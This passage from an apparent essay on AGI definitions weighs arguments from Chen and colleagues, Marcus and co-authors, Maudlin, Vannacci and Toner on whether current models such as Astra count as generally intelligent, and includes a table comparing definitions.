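Months before OpenAI released Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people stop demanding more of machines than of one another. Johnson explains in an article for their university that they look for breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. Their first tier of evidence is adequate conversation, the second includes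 gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because very few humans reach it.

Chen and colleagues require a machine to match the flexible competence of an individual person. This argument uses neither criterion as it stands, since the machine doesn't have to outcompete humans or resemble one. Their standard is lower than most readings of the environment criterion, so someone who thinks AGI must beat professionals at most jobs could accept all their evidence and reject their conclusion.

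They think anthropocentric bias explains the common objections that a general intelligence must have a body, act on its own initiative and learn from fewer examples than models need. They point out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that answers any question correctly when asked, would be intelligent without acting on its own initiative. And a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year.

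The last reply is right about skill but irrelevant to anyone who defines intelligence as learning, because two equally strong players can differ greatly in how fast they would learn a new game. Astra's results are a better answer than the analogy because they show fast learning in at least one kind of unfamiliar environment.

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected to the other two replies. He suggested that general intelligence requires transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively. He added that the argument for requiring a body is really an argument for requiring the ability to respond to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. This version of the objection is not anthropocentric, since an octopus or a robot could meet its requirements. Astra partly meets them too. In the games, it receives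 feedback and must work out its own goals, though someone else decides that it will play.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing success on benchmarks with flexibility in the real world. They appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition and say current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Their examples predate Astra, and the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to train for than published exam questions. But their worry about long tasks still applies to Astra, because ARC-AGI-3 does not test long tasks.

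They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, without a general grasp of what a person is. In one study, language models often gave news sources the same ratings as people did, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, whereas people were more cautious. This argument fits poorly with the appeal to Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence by results alone. It is more useful as a warning that test results may not predict performance elsewhere. A model that is confident for the wrong reasons may do well on a test but badly in a new environment, which would count against it under Legg and Hutter's definition too.

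Tim Maudlin defends the use of such background knowledge. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in an ordinary grocery, he says, but not if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, we can infer more from a human's exam result than from that of a machine that a large team of engineers built to produce good answers. He is right that the two inferences differ, but this is a reason to test machines more thoroughly, on unfamiliar problems, not to ignore their results.

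Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*. Engineers optimised language models to predict text, and he says this is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not attribute intelligence to them. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. No machine seems able to meet this standard, since everything a computer does has some mechanical explanation. By the same standard, people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained human thought, even though they would still be intelligent.

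### Uneven progress and rival definitions

In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question posed in the Nature commentary, because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities and AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. According to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, this ambiguity has started to matter because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so it may satisfy one definition of AGI years before another. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, they would have met most definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them.

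Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single place from a distance but not from inside. In the early 2000s, the term pointed clearly enough away from programs that only filtered spam or read postcodes. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. Astra's position depends on which of the definitions she lists one applies:

| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| Efficiently acquires new skills outside its training data (Chollet) | Good for short games, missing for skills that take months |
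| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Too little direct comparison with people; no physical work |
| Has all the cognitive capabilities humans have (Hassabis) | Not established; results are uneven and some faculties untested |
| Solves varied problems and controls itself, with its own worries and feelings (Pennachin and Goertzel) | Good for varied problems; no test of the rest |

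More evidence could settle the first two rows. To settle the last row, people would first have to agree on what would show that a machine has worries and feelings, and on whether a general intelligence needs them.

Toner would rather drop the term and name specific changes, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Testing whether AI is as adaptable as humans still requires someone to choose the tasks, and Astra could pass if they chose games but fail if they chose jobs. Self-sufficiency is much easier to check, and Astra lacks it because it runs in data centres that people build, power and repair.
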